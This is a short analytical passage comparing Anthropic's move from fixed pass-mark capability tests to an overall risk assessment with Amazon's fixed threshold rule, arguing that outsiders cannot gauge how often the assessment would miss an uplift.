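Anthropic's policy has also moved away from tests with a definite pass mark. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score leaves out, as it did when Anthropic declined to clear Opus 4 at 2.53-fold. But outsiders cannot work out how often the CB-2 assessment would miss a given uplift, as they could with Amazon's fixed rule, unless Anthropic says what result would have changed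 its mind.
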